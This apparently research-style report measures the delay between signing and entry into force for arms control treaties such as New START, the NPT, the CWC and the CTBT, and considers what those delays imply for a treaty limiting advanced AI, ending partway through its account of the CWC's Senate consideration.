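# How long arms control treaties take to enter into force, and what that implies for an AI treaty

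## What happens between signing a treaty and being bound by it

On 8 April 2010, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, a treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty did not bind either country until 5 February 2011, apart from a few provisions that the two governments applied provisionally.

A state that signs an arms control treaty endorses the text but usually doesn't yet take on the obligations in it. Those begin at entry into force, the date on which the treaty becomes binding on the states that have accepted it. Before that date, each government normally has to win approval at home and then formally notify the others. The wait has ranged from a few months to several years, and some signed treaties never took effect.

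Nuclear arms control is one model for limiting advanced AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 strategic nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as perhaps the closest existing agreement to the kind it discusses. But some forecasters expect AI that can do most AI research, or that exceeds humans broadly, within about one to five years. New START entered into force 303 days after it was signed, and a delay that long would take up most of a one-year window or about a sixth of a five-year one. Negotiation would add to the delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cautions that new treaties can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would not necessarily shorten this by much. How long have arms control treaties taken to become binding, and why? Could a ratified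 treaty limiting AI take effect before the systems it is meant to limit exist?

### From an agreed text to a treaty in force

The general rules for making treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states concluded on 23 May 1969 but which did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. The United States has never ratified it. Even so, the legislative attorney Stephen Mulligan reports in *International Law and Agreements* (2023) that American courts and the executive branch generally treat it as reflecting customary international law on many matters, meaning rules that arise from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal obligation. However, he also cites a witness who told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate believes the Convention departs from customary law in important respects.

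Negotiators, who are usually diplomats answering to a president or prime minister, first settle the text. If only two states are negotiating, both must agree to it. At an international conference, Article 9 of the Convention lets two-thirds of the states present and voting adopt a text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The negotiators then make the wording final, for instance by initialling it.

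Signature comes next. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign by virtue of their office, but anyone else generally needs written authorisation, known as full powers. Two states usually sign a treaty at a single ceremony. A multilateral treaty opens for signature on a set date, and governments can sign at any time after that or, for some treaties, until a closing date.

Each government then submits the treaty to its legislature for debate and a vote, if its constitution requires that. Constitutions differ on who must approve a treaty. For New START, only the Senate voted in the United States, while both chambers voted in Russia, the Duma on 25 January 2011 and the Federation Council a day later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). A state generally faces no time limit for ratifying a treaty it has signed, according to the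 United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). The interval gives governments time to obtain approval and pass any laws they need to carry out the treaty.

In international law, ratification is a state's final, formal acceptance of a treaty. It is normally an act of the executive and comes after the legislature's vote, though people often call the vote itself "ratification". The head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs an instrument of ratification, the document that records this acceptance. The state is not committed until that document is delivered. Under Article 16, two parties normally exchange their instruments, while parties to a multilateral treaty deposit theirs with a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records and counts its ratifications. The UN Secretary-General was depositary for more than 550 treaties in 2012, and an instrument sent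 to the Secretary-General takes effect only when it is deposited at UN headquarters in New York.

Entry into force is the last stage. It happens automatically once the conditions in the treaty's entry-into-force clause are met. The clause specifies which ratifications are required and any waiting period after them. Under Article 24 of the Convention, the negotiating states decide what the clause says. If they have not agreed on anything, the default rule is that the treaty enters into force once all of them have consented to be bound. Because the clause must have legal effect before the rest of the treaty does, Article 24 also provides that such procedural provisions apply from the moment the negotiators adopt the text.

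New START's entry-into-force clause was among the simplest, and the treaty took effect when the United States and Russia exchanged instruments of ratification. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov exchanged them in Munich on 5 February 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, and the treaty bound both countries from that day.

Multilateral clauses are usually more elaborate. They may require a minimum number of ratifications (a threshold) or ratification by particular states (a named-state condition). Many add a waiting period, a fixed time between the last required ratification and entry into force. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, one of the handbook's examples, required 60 ratifications and then a wait until the first day of the month after the 60th day following the last of them. A state that ratifies before such conditions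 are met has consented to the treaty but is not yet bound by it. In the Convention, such a state is a "contracting State", and it becomes a "party" when the treaty enters into force for it.

States do not have to follow this sequence. Article 11 lets a state consent to be bound in several ways, including signature, ratification, accession (a single step for a state that did not sign) and any other means the states agree on. Under Article 12, a signature alone is binding if the treaty gives it that effect, or if the negotiating states agreed or intended that it should. Article 14 requires ratification if the treaty provides for it, the negotiators agreed on it, or a representative signed subject to it. An arms control treaty could therefore legally enter into force on signature. According to the handbook, however, states use binding signatures mostly in bilateral treaties and rarely in multilateral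 ones. The obstacle is largely domestic, because many constitutions require a legislature's approval and governments want that approval before they commit themselves.

Article 25 also allows states to apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force. One part of New START's Protocol covers provisional application, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's outline.

### What a signature obliges a state to do

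Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified the treaty and is waiting for it to enter into force, as long as entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The Convention does not define what counts as an undue delay.

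Article 18 constrains a country much less than a treaty in force does. Article 26 requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith, while Article 18 rules out only conduct that would defeat the treaty's purpose. According to the United Nations handbook, a signature subject to ratification creates no positive obligations under the treaty. A country that has only signed a treaty capping its missiles therefore need not dismantle any of them. Whether it may keep building more in the meantime is debatable, and probably depends on how many it builds and how fast.

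A state can also leave a treaty more easily before ratifying it than after. Once New START was in force, a party that wanted to withdraw had to notify the other of extraordinary events that had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the treaty would end three months after the notice arrived. A signatory that has not ratified only has to make clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, so the duty in Article 18 binds it only to the extent that the duty is also customary law.

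### The American route

Under the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present, that means 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty. New START took 303 days to go from signing to entry into force, and 258 of those days had passed when the Senate consented.

The president first sends the signed treaty to the Senate with supporting documents. The Senate refers it to its Committee on Foreign Relations, which can send it back to the full Senate with a favourable report, an unfavourable one or no recommendation. The committee can also do nothing, and a treaty can stay pending for decades. Unlike a bill, which lapses at the end of each two-year Congress, a treaty stays before the Senate until the Senate makes a final decision on it or agrees to return it to the president, according to the Congressional Research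 Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it when a Congress ends, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again.

If the committee reports the treaty, it goes on the Senate's Executive Calendar and must stay there for one day. Senators may then consider the text and propose amendments to it, though they often agree to skip this step. After another day they turn to the resolution of ratification, the motion by which the Senate gives its advice and consent. The resolution needs a two-thirds vote to pass, though amendments to it need only a simple majority. Debate has no fixed limit unless the Senate votes to close it, after which 30 hours remain.

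The Senate's mandatory waits add up to two days, and senators can waive them by unanimous consent. When a treaty spends months in the Senate, the delay comes from things the rules leave open, such as when the committee acts, when the leadership schedules the debate, and what it takes to get 67 votes.

Senators often attach conditions in return for those votes. Mulligan distinguishes reservations, which change what the United States undertakes and need the other party's acceptance, from understandings, which interpret the text, and declarations, which state the Senate's position on related matters. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting these conditions. For New START, the Senate required the president to pledge to seek further negotiations with Russia, according to Arms Control Today's *New START in Force; Missile Defense Looms* (2011). The conditions can be lengthy. The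 Senate's resolution on the 2002 Moscow Treaty, an earlier US–Russian agreement on nuclear arms, was longer than the treaty, according to *The Basics of Treaty Ratification in the U.S. Senate* (2010) by the advocacy group Council for a Livable World.

The president, not the Senate, ratifies US treaties (*Treaties*, US Senate), and may decline to even after the Senate has consented. Arthur Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, describes the remaining steps in an interview (*Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*). If the president goes ahead, the Secretary of State prepares the instrument of ratification, which contains most or all of the Senate's resolution, and affixes the Great Seal. With a bilateral treaty, the other government must then be satisfied that the American ratification, including its conditions, is consistent with its own before the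 two sides exchange instruments of ratification. Obama signed the instrument for New START on 2 February 2011, three days before the exchange in Munich.

### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

In American usage, a treaty is a binding international agreement that the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the senators present have consented. An executive agreement is also binding under international law, but the president concludes it without the Senate's advice and consent. A political commitment is a joint statement or undertaking between governments that is not legally binding and needs no ratification.

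International lawyers use "treaty" more broadly, for any binding agreement between states, including executive agreements. Scholars cited in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) found that treaties in the narrower American sense make up less than 7 percent of the international agreements the United States has made since the era of the Second World War. Congress authorised most executive agreements in advance by statute.

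An administration therefore has some choice about whether to face the two-thirds vote. The State Department weighs eight factors in deciding, one of which is the preference of Congress. Senators can also push for a treaty. Rynearson recalls a chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments unless the president submitted a particular agreement as a treaty. Most of the major nuclear arms agreements have gone to the Senate as treaties. In this report, an AI treaty is a ratified, legally binding agreement that limits the development of advanced AI, so a joint declaration by governments would not count, whatever its political weight.

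### How the lag is counted

A treaty's lag is the number of days from signature to entry into force, or from opening for signature if the treaty is multilateral. The day of signature counts as day zero, so New START's lag is 303 days.

The lag excludes negotiation and implementation. Formal talks on New START began on 24 April 2009, almost a year before the signing, and the two countries had seven years from entry into force to meet the treaty's limits on missiles, bombers and warheads. The lag also excludes any time between the adoption of a multilateral treaty's text and its opening for signature. For example, the UN General Assembly adopted a convention on negotiable cargo documents on 15 December 2025, and a United Nations notice put its opening for signature in the second half of 2026.

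Entry into force is the date on which a treaty first binds anyone. Under Article 24, a state that ratifies later is bound only from the date of its own consent, unless the treaty sets another date. A multilateral treaty can therefore enter into force quickly while an important state stays outside it for years. A treaty may also take effect later in domestic law than in international law. Mulligan points out that American courts cannot enforce some treaty provisions until Congress passes legislation to implement them.

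## The measured delays, treaty by treaty

The table below gives the delay for eight arms control treaties that are often cited as precedents. Two have not entered into force. Of the rest, the fastest took 130 days and the slowest took 1,567, or a little over four years.

| Treaty | What it limits or bans | Signature or opening for signature | Entry into force | Lag (days) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
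| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 612 | In force |
| SALT I (two agreements) | US and Soviet missile defences and long-range missiles | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 130 | Took effect; the missile defence treaty ended in 2002 |
| SALT II | US and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers | 18 June 1979 | Never | None | Abandoned |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 176 | Took effect; ended in 2019 |
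| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 1,223 | Took effect; expired in 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Chemical weapons | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 1,567 | In force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | All nuclear explosions | 24 September 1996 | Not yet | 11,029 by 5 December 2026 | Pending |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 303 | Took effect; its term ended in February 2026 |

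Most of these dates come from SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm that takes its treaty data mainly from the depositaries. They almost always match the dates in American government sources. The U.S. Department of Defense gives the same two dates for the INF Treaty, and the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) gives the same day of entry into force for START I and the same opening date for the CWC. That catalogue dates the signing of New START to 10 April 2010, which would cut the lag to 301 days, but this is almost certainly a misprint, since the U.S. Department of Defense and another Congressional Research Service report both give 8 April. SIPRI's list leaves out SALT II, but the treaty's text, *SALT II* (1979), records the signing in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

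### Why SALT I counts once

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement capped the missiles themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both on 26 May 1972, according to the U.S. State Department's *211. Editorial Note*. The ABM Treaty entered into force on 3 October 1972, according to SIPRI. The Interim Agreement entered into force the same day, when the governments exchanged acceptances, according to the published text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972).

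There were legally two instruments, but they came out of one negotiation and the same two governments accepted them on the same day, so the second adds almost no evidence about how long entry into force takes. Counting both would lower the median lag of the completed cases from about 458 days to 303, only because one fast episode would be entered twice.

### How the failures change the median

The six completed lags, from shortest to longest, are 130, 176, 303, 612, 1,223 and 1,567 days. The median is 457.5 days, or about fifteen months. START I and the CWC pull the mean up to 668.5 days. Neither figure describes a typical case, and no treaty took between 303 and 612 days.

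Unlike a mean, a median can include SALT II and the CTBT, which have no completed lag, because it only requires the treaties to be in order. SALT II never took effect, and the CTBT has already been open for signature about seven times as long as the CWC took to enter into force, so both belong at the slow end whatever happens next. With them included, the middle two of the eight treaties are the NPT at 612 days and START I at 1,223. Their midpoint is about 918 days, but the data don't support a figure that exact. They show only that half of the eight treaties were in force by day 612, and that a majority were not until day 1,223.

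So the median could be fifteen months or somewhere between twenty months and forty, depending only on what one does with two treaties. The longer range is the better guide for anyone planning a new agreement. The fifteen-month figure is the median lag of treaties that did enter into force, and on the day of signing nobody knows whether a treaty will be one of those. Leaving out the failures removes cases only from the slow end, so the error always makes treaties look faster than they are. (Average the times of everyone who finished a marathon and you learn little about how likely a new runner is to finish in four hours, if a quarter of the field dropped out.)

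Abandoned treaties are easy to overlook when computing delays, because reference lists tend to keep the treaties that still matter. The table of selected treaties in the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) includes the CTBT but no abandoned treaties. It omits SALT II and the 1993 US–Russian treaty START II, neither of which took effect.

### Abandoned and pending treaties

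SALT II and the CTBT failed in different ways. President Jimmy Carter sent SALT II to the Senate four days after signing it. On 3 January 1980, 199 days after the signing, he asked the Senate majority leader to delay the floor debate, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Senate never took up the treaty again, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* gives 31 December 1985 as the date the treaty was due to expire. After that date there was nothing left to bring into force, so SALT II has no lag to measure.

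The CTBT could still enter into force, so we know only a minimum for its lag. The treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. In 2025, the Congressional Research Service counted 35 that had ratified. If the other nine had all ratified on 5 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 3 June 2027, with a lag of 11,209 days. That minimum grows by one day for each day that passes before the last state ratifies.

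That is very unlikely. The United States, Russia and China are still refusing to ratify (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press, 2026). The total number of ratifications is also a poor guide to progress. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026), but it is not one of the 44. The number of ratifications among those 44 has fallen from 36 to 35 since the start of 2023, because Russia revoked its ratification that November.

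The CTBT may still enter into force, so "never" would be the wrong entry for it in this table. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a US–Soviet limit on the size of underground nuclear tests, was signed in July 1974 and entered into force in December 1990. Anyone compiling this table in 1989 would have had good reason to list that treaty as a failure.

The distinction also affects the arithmetic. Survival analysis is the standard statistical method for handling waits that have not finished, and medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Each unfinished case counts for as long as it was observed and then drops out. The method assumes that the cases that drop out would have gone on to finish at about the same rate as the others. That assumption is plainly false for SALT II but harmless for the CTBT, which has already waited longer than any treaty in the table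 took to enter into force.

Treating SALT II as merely unfinished when Carter asked for the delay on day 199 would raise the estimated chance that a signed treaty is in force within five years from 75 percent, the plain count of six out of eight, to 85 percent. The increase comes entirely from assuming that an abandoned treaty still had a chance. Two of the eight treaties were already in force by day 199, which leaves 6/8 still waiting. Dropping SALT II leaves five treaties, so when New START takes effect next, the estimated fraction still waiting falls to 6/8 × 4/5, or 60 percent. The NPT brings it down to 45 percent, START I to 30 and the CWC to 15, which leaves 85 percent in force.

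### How many were in force by a given date

Counting the treaties in force by a given date avoids most of these difficulties. The CTBT missed all the deadlines below long ago, so the count doesn't require a guess about it, and SALT II counts as not in force.

| In force within | All eight | Five US–Soviet or US–Russian | Three multilateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 year | 3 | 3 | 0 |
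| 2 years | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 years | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The three treaties that took effect within a year (SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START) were all between Washington and Moscow. In these eight cases, two-party treaties look much faster than multilateral ones. The median is 303 days for the five two-party treaties, including SALT II at the slow end, and 1,567 days for the three multilateral treaties.

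Some of the counts depend on small differences in timing. The INF Treaty entered into force one week before the six-month mark, and a slightly longer Senate debate would have halved the count in the six-month row.

### A wider set of treaties

The eight core cases are famous treaties, which may not be typical. A second set of nine, used here only for their dates, gives some idea of how much the results depend on which treaties are chosen.

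The nine treaties were concluded since 1963 and either limit weapons, nuclear testing or the arms trade, or help to verify such limits. Each is either open to all states or between the two sides of the Cold War (or their successors). The set excludes treaties about particular places (such as outer space or nuclear-free regions), conventions on the conduct of war or on single types of conventional weapon, and amendments to existing treaties. All dates are from SIPRI.

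| Treaty | What it does | Signature or opening for signature | Entry into force | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear tests except underground | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 66 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans biological weapons | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 1,080 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Caps US and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons | 3 July 1974 | 11 December 1990 | 6,005 |
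| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | Limits tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe | 19 November 1990 | 9 November 1992 | 721 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Allows unarmed surveillance flights | 24 March 1992 | 1 January 2002 | 3,570 |
| START II | Would have cut US and Russian warheads further | 3 January 1993 | Never | None |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT, or Moscow Treaty) | Cut deployed US and Russian warheads | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | 373 |
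| Arms Trade Treaty | Sets rules for the trade in conventional arms | 3 June 2013 | 24 December 2014 | 569 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) | Bans nuclear weapons for its parties | 20 September 2017 | 22 January 2021 | 1,220 |

The Partial Test Ban's delay can be counted from two dates. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed it on 5 August 1963, and it opened to everyone else three days later. It entered into force 66 days after the first date and 63 days after the second. Either way, this multilateral treaty was the fastest in both tables.

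The other nine treaties are slower than the core eight. Their median is 1,080 days, or almost three years, with START II ranked slowest. Only the Partial Test Ban took effect within a year, and SORT took a year and eight days. The median of all seventeen is also 1,080 days.

The selection rule affects this result. SIPRI lists six other treaties since 1963 that are open to all states and restrict weapons or methods of war, and most entered into force fairly quickly. The Outer Space Treaty took 256 days, the landmine convention 453, the Seabed Treaty 462, the convention on environmental modification 505 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions 606. The slowest, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, took 966. Adding all six brings the total to 23 treaties and the median back down to 612 days.

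| | Core eight | Nine added | All 17 | 23 with the six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force within 6 months | 2 (25%) | 1 (11%) | 3 (18%) | 3 (13%) |
| Within 1 year | 3 (38%) | 1 (11%) | 4 (24%) | 5 (22%) |
| Within 2 years | 4 (50%) | 4 (44%) | 8 (47%) | 13 (57%) |
| Within 5 years | 6 (75%) | 6 (67%) | 12 (71%) | 18 (78%) |
| Median lag in days, failures included | 612 to 1,223 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 612 |

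Roughly half of the treaties were in force within two years and roughly three-quarters within five, whichever set of treaties is used. The share in force within one year varies more, from 38 percent for the core eight to a little over 20 percent for the larger groups, so the famous cases probably make a quick start look more likely than it is.

Adding the Threshold Test Ban, START II and SORT also shrinks the advantage of two-party treaties. Of the resulting eight treaties between Washington and Moscow, five took effect within five years, three of them within one. Another took more than sixteen years, and two never took effect. Of the fifteen multilateral treaties among the 23, only two took effect within a year, but thirteen did within five. Two-party treaties often took effect quickly when they succeeded, but they seem to have been riskier because they failed more often.

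A few choices about which treaties to count could reasonably have gone the other way. The list omits the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 because it was a companion to the Threshold Test Ban and entered into force with it. Counting it would add another delay of more than fourteen years. The list also omits the 1999 agreement to adapt the CFE Treaty because it was an amendment. Only three of its thirty signatories had deposited ratifications by 2023, so it would be a fourth failure if counted as a separate treaty. Regional nuclear-free zone treaties would add both short and long delays, since the Latin American one took 433 days and the African one more than thirteen years.

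### What so few cases can support

The United States and the Soviet Union brought limits on their main nuclear forces into effect 130 days after signing them, so an arms control treaty doesn't have to take years to enter into force. But the CTBT is still not in force after thirty years and 179 ratifications.

Estimating a probability is much harder. With only eight treaties in the core set, a single treaty changes any share by 12.5 percentage points. The median for the six completed cases is also sensitive to single treaties. Removing any one of the three fastest raises it to 612 days, and removing any one of the three slowest lowers it to 303. Even if the eight were a random sample from a large population of treaties, three of eight entering into force within a year would be compatible with a true one-year rate of about 9 to 76 percent (95 percent interval).

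These treaties are not a random sample, nor are they independent of one another. The same two governments account for five of the eight core cases, and what happened to one of their treaties could decide what happened to another. Russia renounced START II on 14 June 2002, the day after the United States' withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect. The tables therefore contain fewer independent pieces of evidence than rows. They also leave out talks that collapsed before signature, because those have no signing date to count from, so the shares apply only to signed treaties and not to proposals.

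The dates are also not enough to tell whether ratification has become slower. Among the 23 treaties, four of the 11 from before 1990 entered into force within a year, compared with one of the 12 since. That could be a real change, or the five quick treaties could be unevenly spread across the sixty years by chance.

The dates also don't show why some treaties took longer than others. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty and START I less than four years apart, but the INF Treaty took 176 days to enter into force and START I took 1,223.

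## How multilateral treaties set their own start date: the NPT and the CWC

Part of the explanation is in the treaties' own text. A two-party treaty takes effect once both sides have accepted it, so negotiators have little to decide about its entry into force. Diallo's study of entry-into-force clauses leaves out two-party treaties because they show so little of the variety in these clauses. When a hundred or more states may join, negotiators have to decide which of them must ratify before anyone is bound. The NPT required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The CWC did not require any particular state to ratify, and it took effect without Russia, which held an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons.

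### What a clause can require

Besides a threshold, a named-state condition and a waiting period, some clauses set the earliest date the treaty allows for its start, however quickly states ratify. The waiting period begins once enough states, including all the named ones, have ratified. The treaty enters into force when that period ends or on the earliest date allowed, whichever is later.

A low threshold is easy to reach. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for instance, needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's own members. But the first states to ratify may be bound while their rivals are still free. Each state might prefer to keep a weapon while the others give it up, which economists call free-riding. They call a threshold a minimum participation rule, and *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro,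 Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) considers whether states adopt such rules to offset the temptation to free-ride. A high threshold makes early ratification less risky, because the treaty doesn't bind a state until enough others have ratified too.

But a threshold sets how many states must ratify, not which ones. Forty ratifications from countries with no nuclear programme would restrain very few weapons. A named-state condition ensures that the important states are in from the start, but it also gives each of them a veto over entry into force. In 1922 France, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States concluded a treaty on submarines and poison gas. It never entered into force because France refused to ratify it, for reasons unrelated to gas, according to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

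The risk of a veto grows quickly with the length of the list. Suppose each named state has a 90 percent chance of ratifying within five years, independently of the others. With three named states, the chance that all ratify is 0.9³, or 73 percent. With 44, the number on the CTBT's list, it is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1 percent. For even odds, each of the 44 would need a better than 98 percent chance. Real governments often wait for one another, which can produce a wave of ratifications or a deadlock, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much harder a long list makes entry into force.

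A waiting period deliberately delays a treaty's start to give governments time to pass laws and set up inspections. It also replaces an open-ended wait with a known date, which mattered a good deal for the CWC.

### The NPT: three governments and forty others

Under Article IX, the NPT would enter into force once its three depositaries (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and 40 other states had ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The article set no waiting period after those ratifications. All three depositaries signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, 1 July 1968, less than three weeks after the UN General Assembly had endorsed the draft by 95 votes to 4.

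Seven weeks later the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, which gave senators who had been about to approve a treaty with Moscow reason to hesitate. Senate leaders tried to put the treaty off until after the November presidential election because they feared it would fall short of the two-thirds majority it needed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Non-Proliferation Treaty Invasion Unsettles Senators*. Albert Gore, a Tennessee senator who had been a delegate at the negotiations in Geneva, said he would force a vote in the Foreign Relations Committee anyway. The committee approved the treaty on 17 September, day 78.

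The full Senate did not vote on the NPT in 1968. Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic presidential candidate, urged it to act at once in his *Statement Vice President Hubert Humphrey* (1968), issued the day after the committee's vote. His Republican opponent, Richard Nixon, who went on to win the election, called for a delay.

On 5 February 1969, about two weeks after taking office, Nixon asked the Senate to approve the treaty. In his *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification* (1969), he acknowledged that he had opposed ratification the previous autumn because of the invasion, which he still condemned. He now judged that the treaty would serve American policy, which he described as negotiation rather than confrontation with the Soviet Union. The Senate voted 36 days later, on 13 March. It defeated amendments from three senators, including one from John Tower of Texas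 about supplying nuclear weapons to NATO allies (Time's *The Nonproliferation Treaty*), and then consented by 83 votes to 15 (Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 16*). With 98 senators voting, approval required 66 votes.

The invasion and the election therefore delayed the treaty in the Senate by about six months, counting from the committee's approval in September to the vote in March. That was 177 days of a total lag of 612. The Senate consented on day 255, and the treaty entered into force 357 days later, so more than half of the lag came after the American vote.

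The Soviet Union had not ratified. It wanted West Germany to sign first, and the American government wanted the two superpowers to ratify together, so in practice West Germany, which Article IX did not mention, was delaying two states that it did. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 6* (1969), Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told the departments concerned that Nixon wanted officials to sound optimistic about other countries but not to press them, "in particular the Federal Republic of Germany", to follow the American lead. West Germany signed in November 1969. The same month, Nixon and the Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, signed their instruments of ratification at almost the same time, according to Time's *Improving the Atmosphere*, at about 11 a.m. in Washington and 7 p.m. in Moscow.

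The treaty was also far short of the number of ratifications it needed. In March 1969, 87 states had signed it, but the American ratification would have brought the number of ratifications to only eleven, according to Time. Even if all three depositaries had deposited their instruments that month, the treaty would have lacked about thirty of the 40 others. Some of those states may have been waiting for the superpowers, in which case earlier American and Soviet ratification would have led them to ratify sooner, but we can't tell from the totals whether they were.

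The United States and the Soviet Union both deposited their instruments on 5 March 1970. A year earlier, the Senate had voted 79 to 15 against an understanding that would have required simultaneous deposit. The treaty had no waiting period, so Nixon could announce in his *Remarks at a Ceremony Marking the Ratification and Entry Into Force* (1970) that it was in force with the completion of the ceremony. The Arms Control Association counts 46 parties on that day, while the Nixon Foundation's *President Nixon and Non-Proliferation* (2016) counts 43, the minimum required.

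The choice of which states to name greatly affected the start date. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and two of them, China and France, refused to sign. China called the treaty discriminatory, while France said it would behave as though it had joined. China acceded in March 1992 and France in August. If Article IX had named all five states, and China and France had still joined when they did, the treaty would have started on 3 August 1992, after 8,799 days instead of 612.

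The clause also did not name the countries most likely to acquire nuclear weapons next, though the treaty was aimed mainly at them. A secret 1963 US Defense Department memorandum had listed eight countries that would probably be able to build such weapons within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. India and Israel have never joined the NPT, so if the clause had required all eight to join, the treaty would still not be in force.

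### The CWC: any 65 states

Any 65 states could bring the CWC into force by ratifying it. Under Article XXI, published in the US Departments of State and Commerce's *Article XXI Entry Into Force*, the convention would start 180 days after the 65th state deposited its ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. A state that ratified after the start would be bound on the 30th day after its own deposit.

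The CWC opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and could have entered into force as early as 13 January 1995 if 65 states had ratified it by 17 July 1994. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) reported that the 65th ratification, from Hungary, arrived on 31 October 1996. The earliest permitted date had long passed by then, so only the 180-day waiting period remained, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Reaching 65 ratifications took 1,387 days, or 89 percent of the time between opening for signature and entry into force, and the waiting period took the rest.

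The CWC took almost four years to reach the 65 ratifications it needed, although that was well under half of the more than 160 states that had signed by the end. A likely reason is how much governments had to prepare. Within 30 days of entry into force, each party had to declare all its chemical weapons and related facilities, and within 90 days it had to close any plants that produced them. The convention also subjected civilian chemical companies to reporting and inspection, which few earlier arms control treaties had done, and it allowed no reservations.

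Neither the United States nor Russia, the only two states that openly possessed chemical weapons, was among the first 65 states to ratify. If Article XXI had required both to ratify, the convention could not have entered into force in April 1997. By not requiring this, the negotiators accepted that the convention might begin without the countries that had the most weapons to destroy. On the day of the 65th ratification, UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali urged states with significant stockpiles to join (United Nations' *Secretary-General Marks Coming into Force of Convention Against Chemical Weapons* (1996)).

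The convention made up for this by putting states that stayed outside at a disadvantage. Parties had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with them, and they had no say in the 41-member Executive Council that would oversee the convention. The deadline for destroying weapons, normally ten years, ran from the convention's start, so the later a state ratified, the less time it would have, as SIPRI noted. In September 1996 *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force*, an editorial in the Harvard Sussex Program's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, predicted that these incentives would push the convention towards universal membership. The prediction was right, and the convention now has 193 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*.

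### The Senate's deadline

The US government signed the CWC on the day it opened for signature but did not submit it to the Senate until 23 November 1993, 314 days later. Four Senate committees held thirteen hearings on it over three Congresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Senators agreed to bring it to the floor in mid-September 1996.

That was seven weeks before a presidential election, and the campaign again interfered. On the evening of 11 September Robert Dole, the Republican candidate and until recently a senator, wrote to Republican senators that he had serious problems with the treaty. Those who had planned to vote for it now had to either oppose it or embarrass their candidate. The White House asked for a postponement, and the next day the Senate cancelled its agreement to take up the treaty. Claiborne Pell said on the floor that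 he regretted the decision and that some of the recent criticism seemed to come from "a simple desire to kill the treaty" (Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996)).

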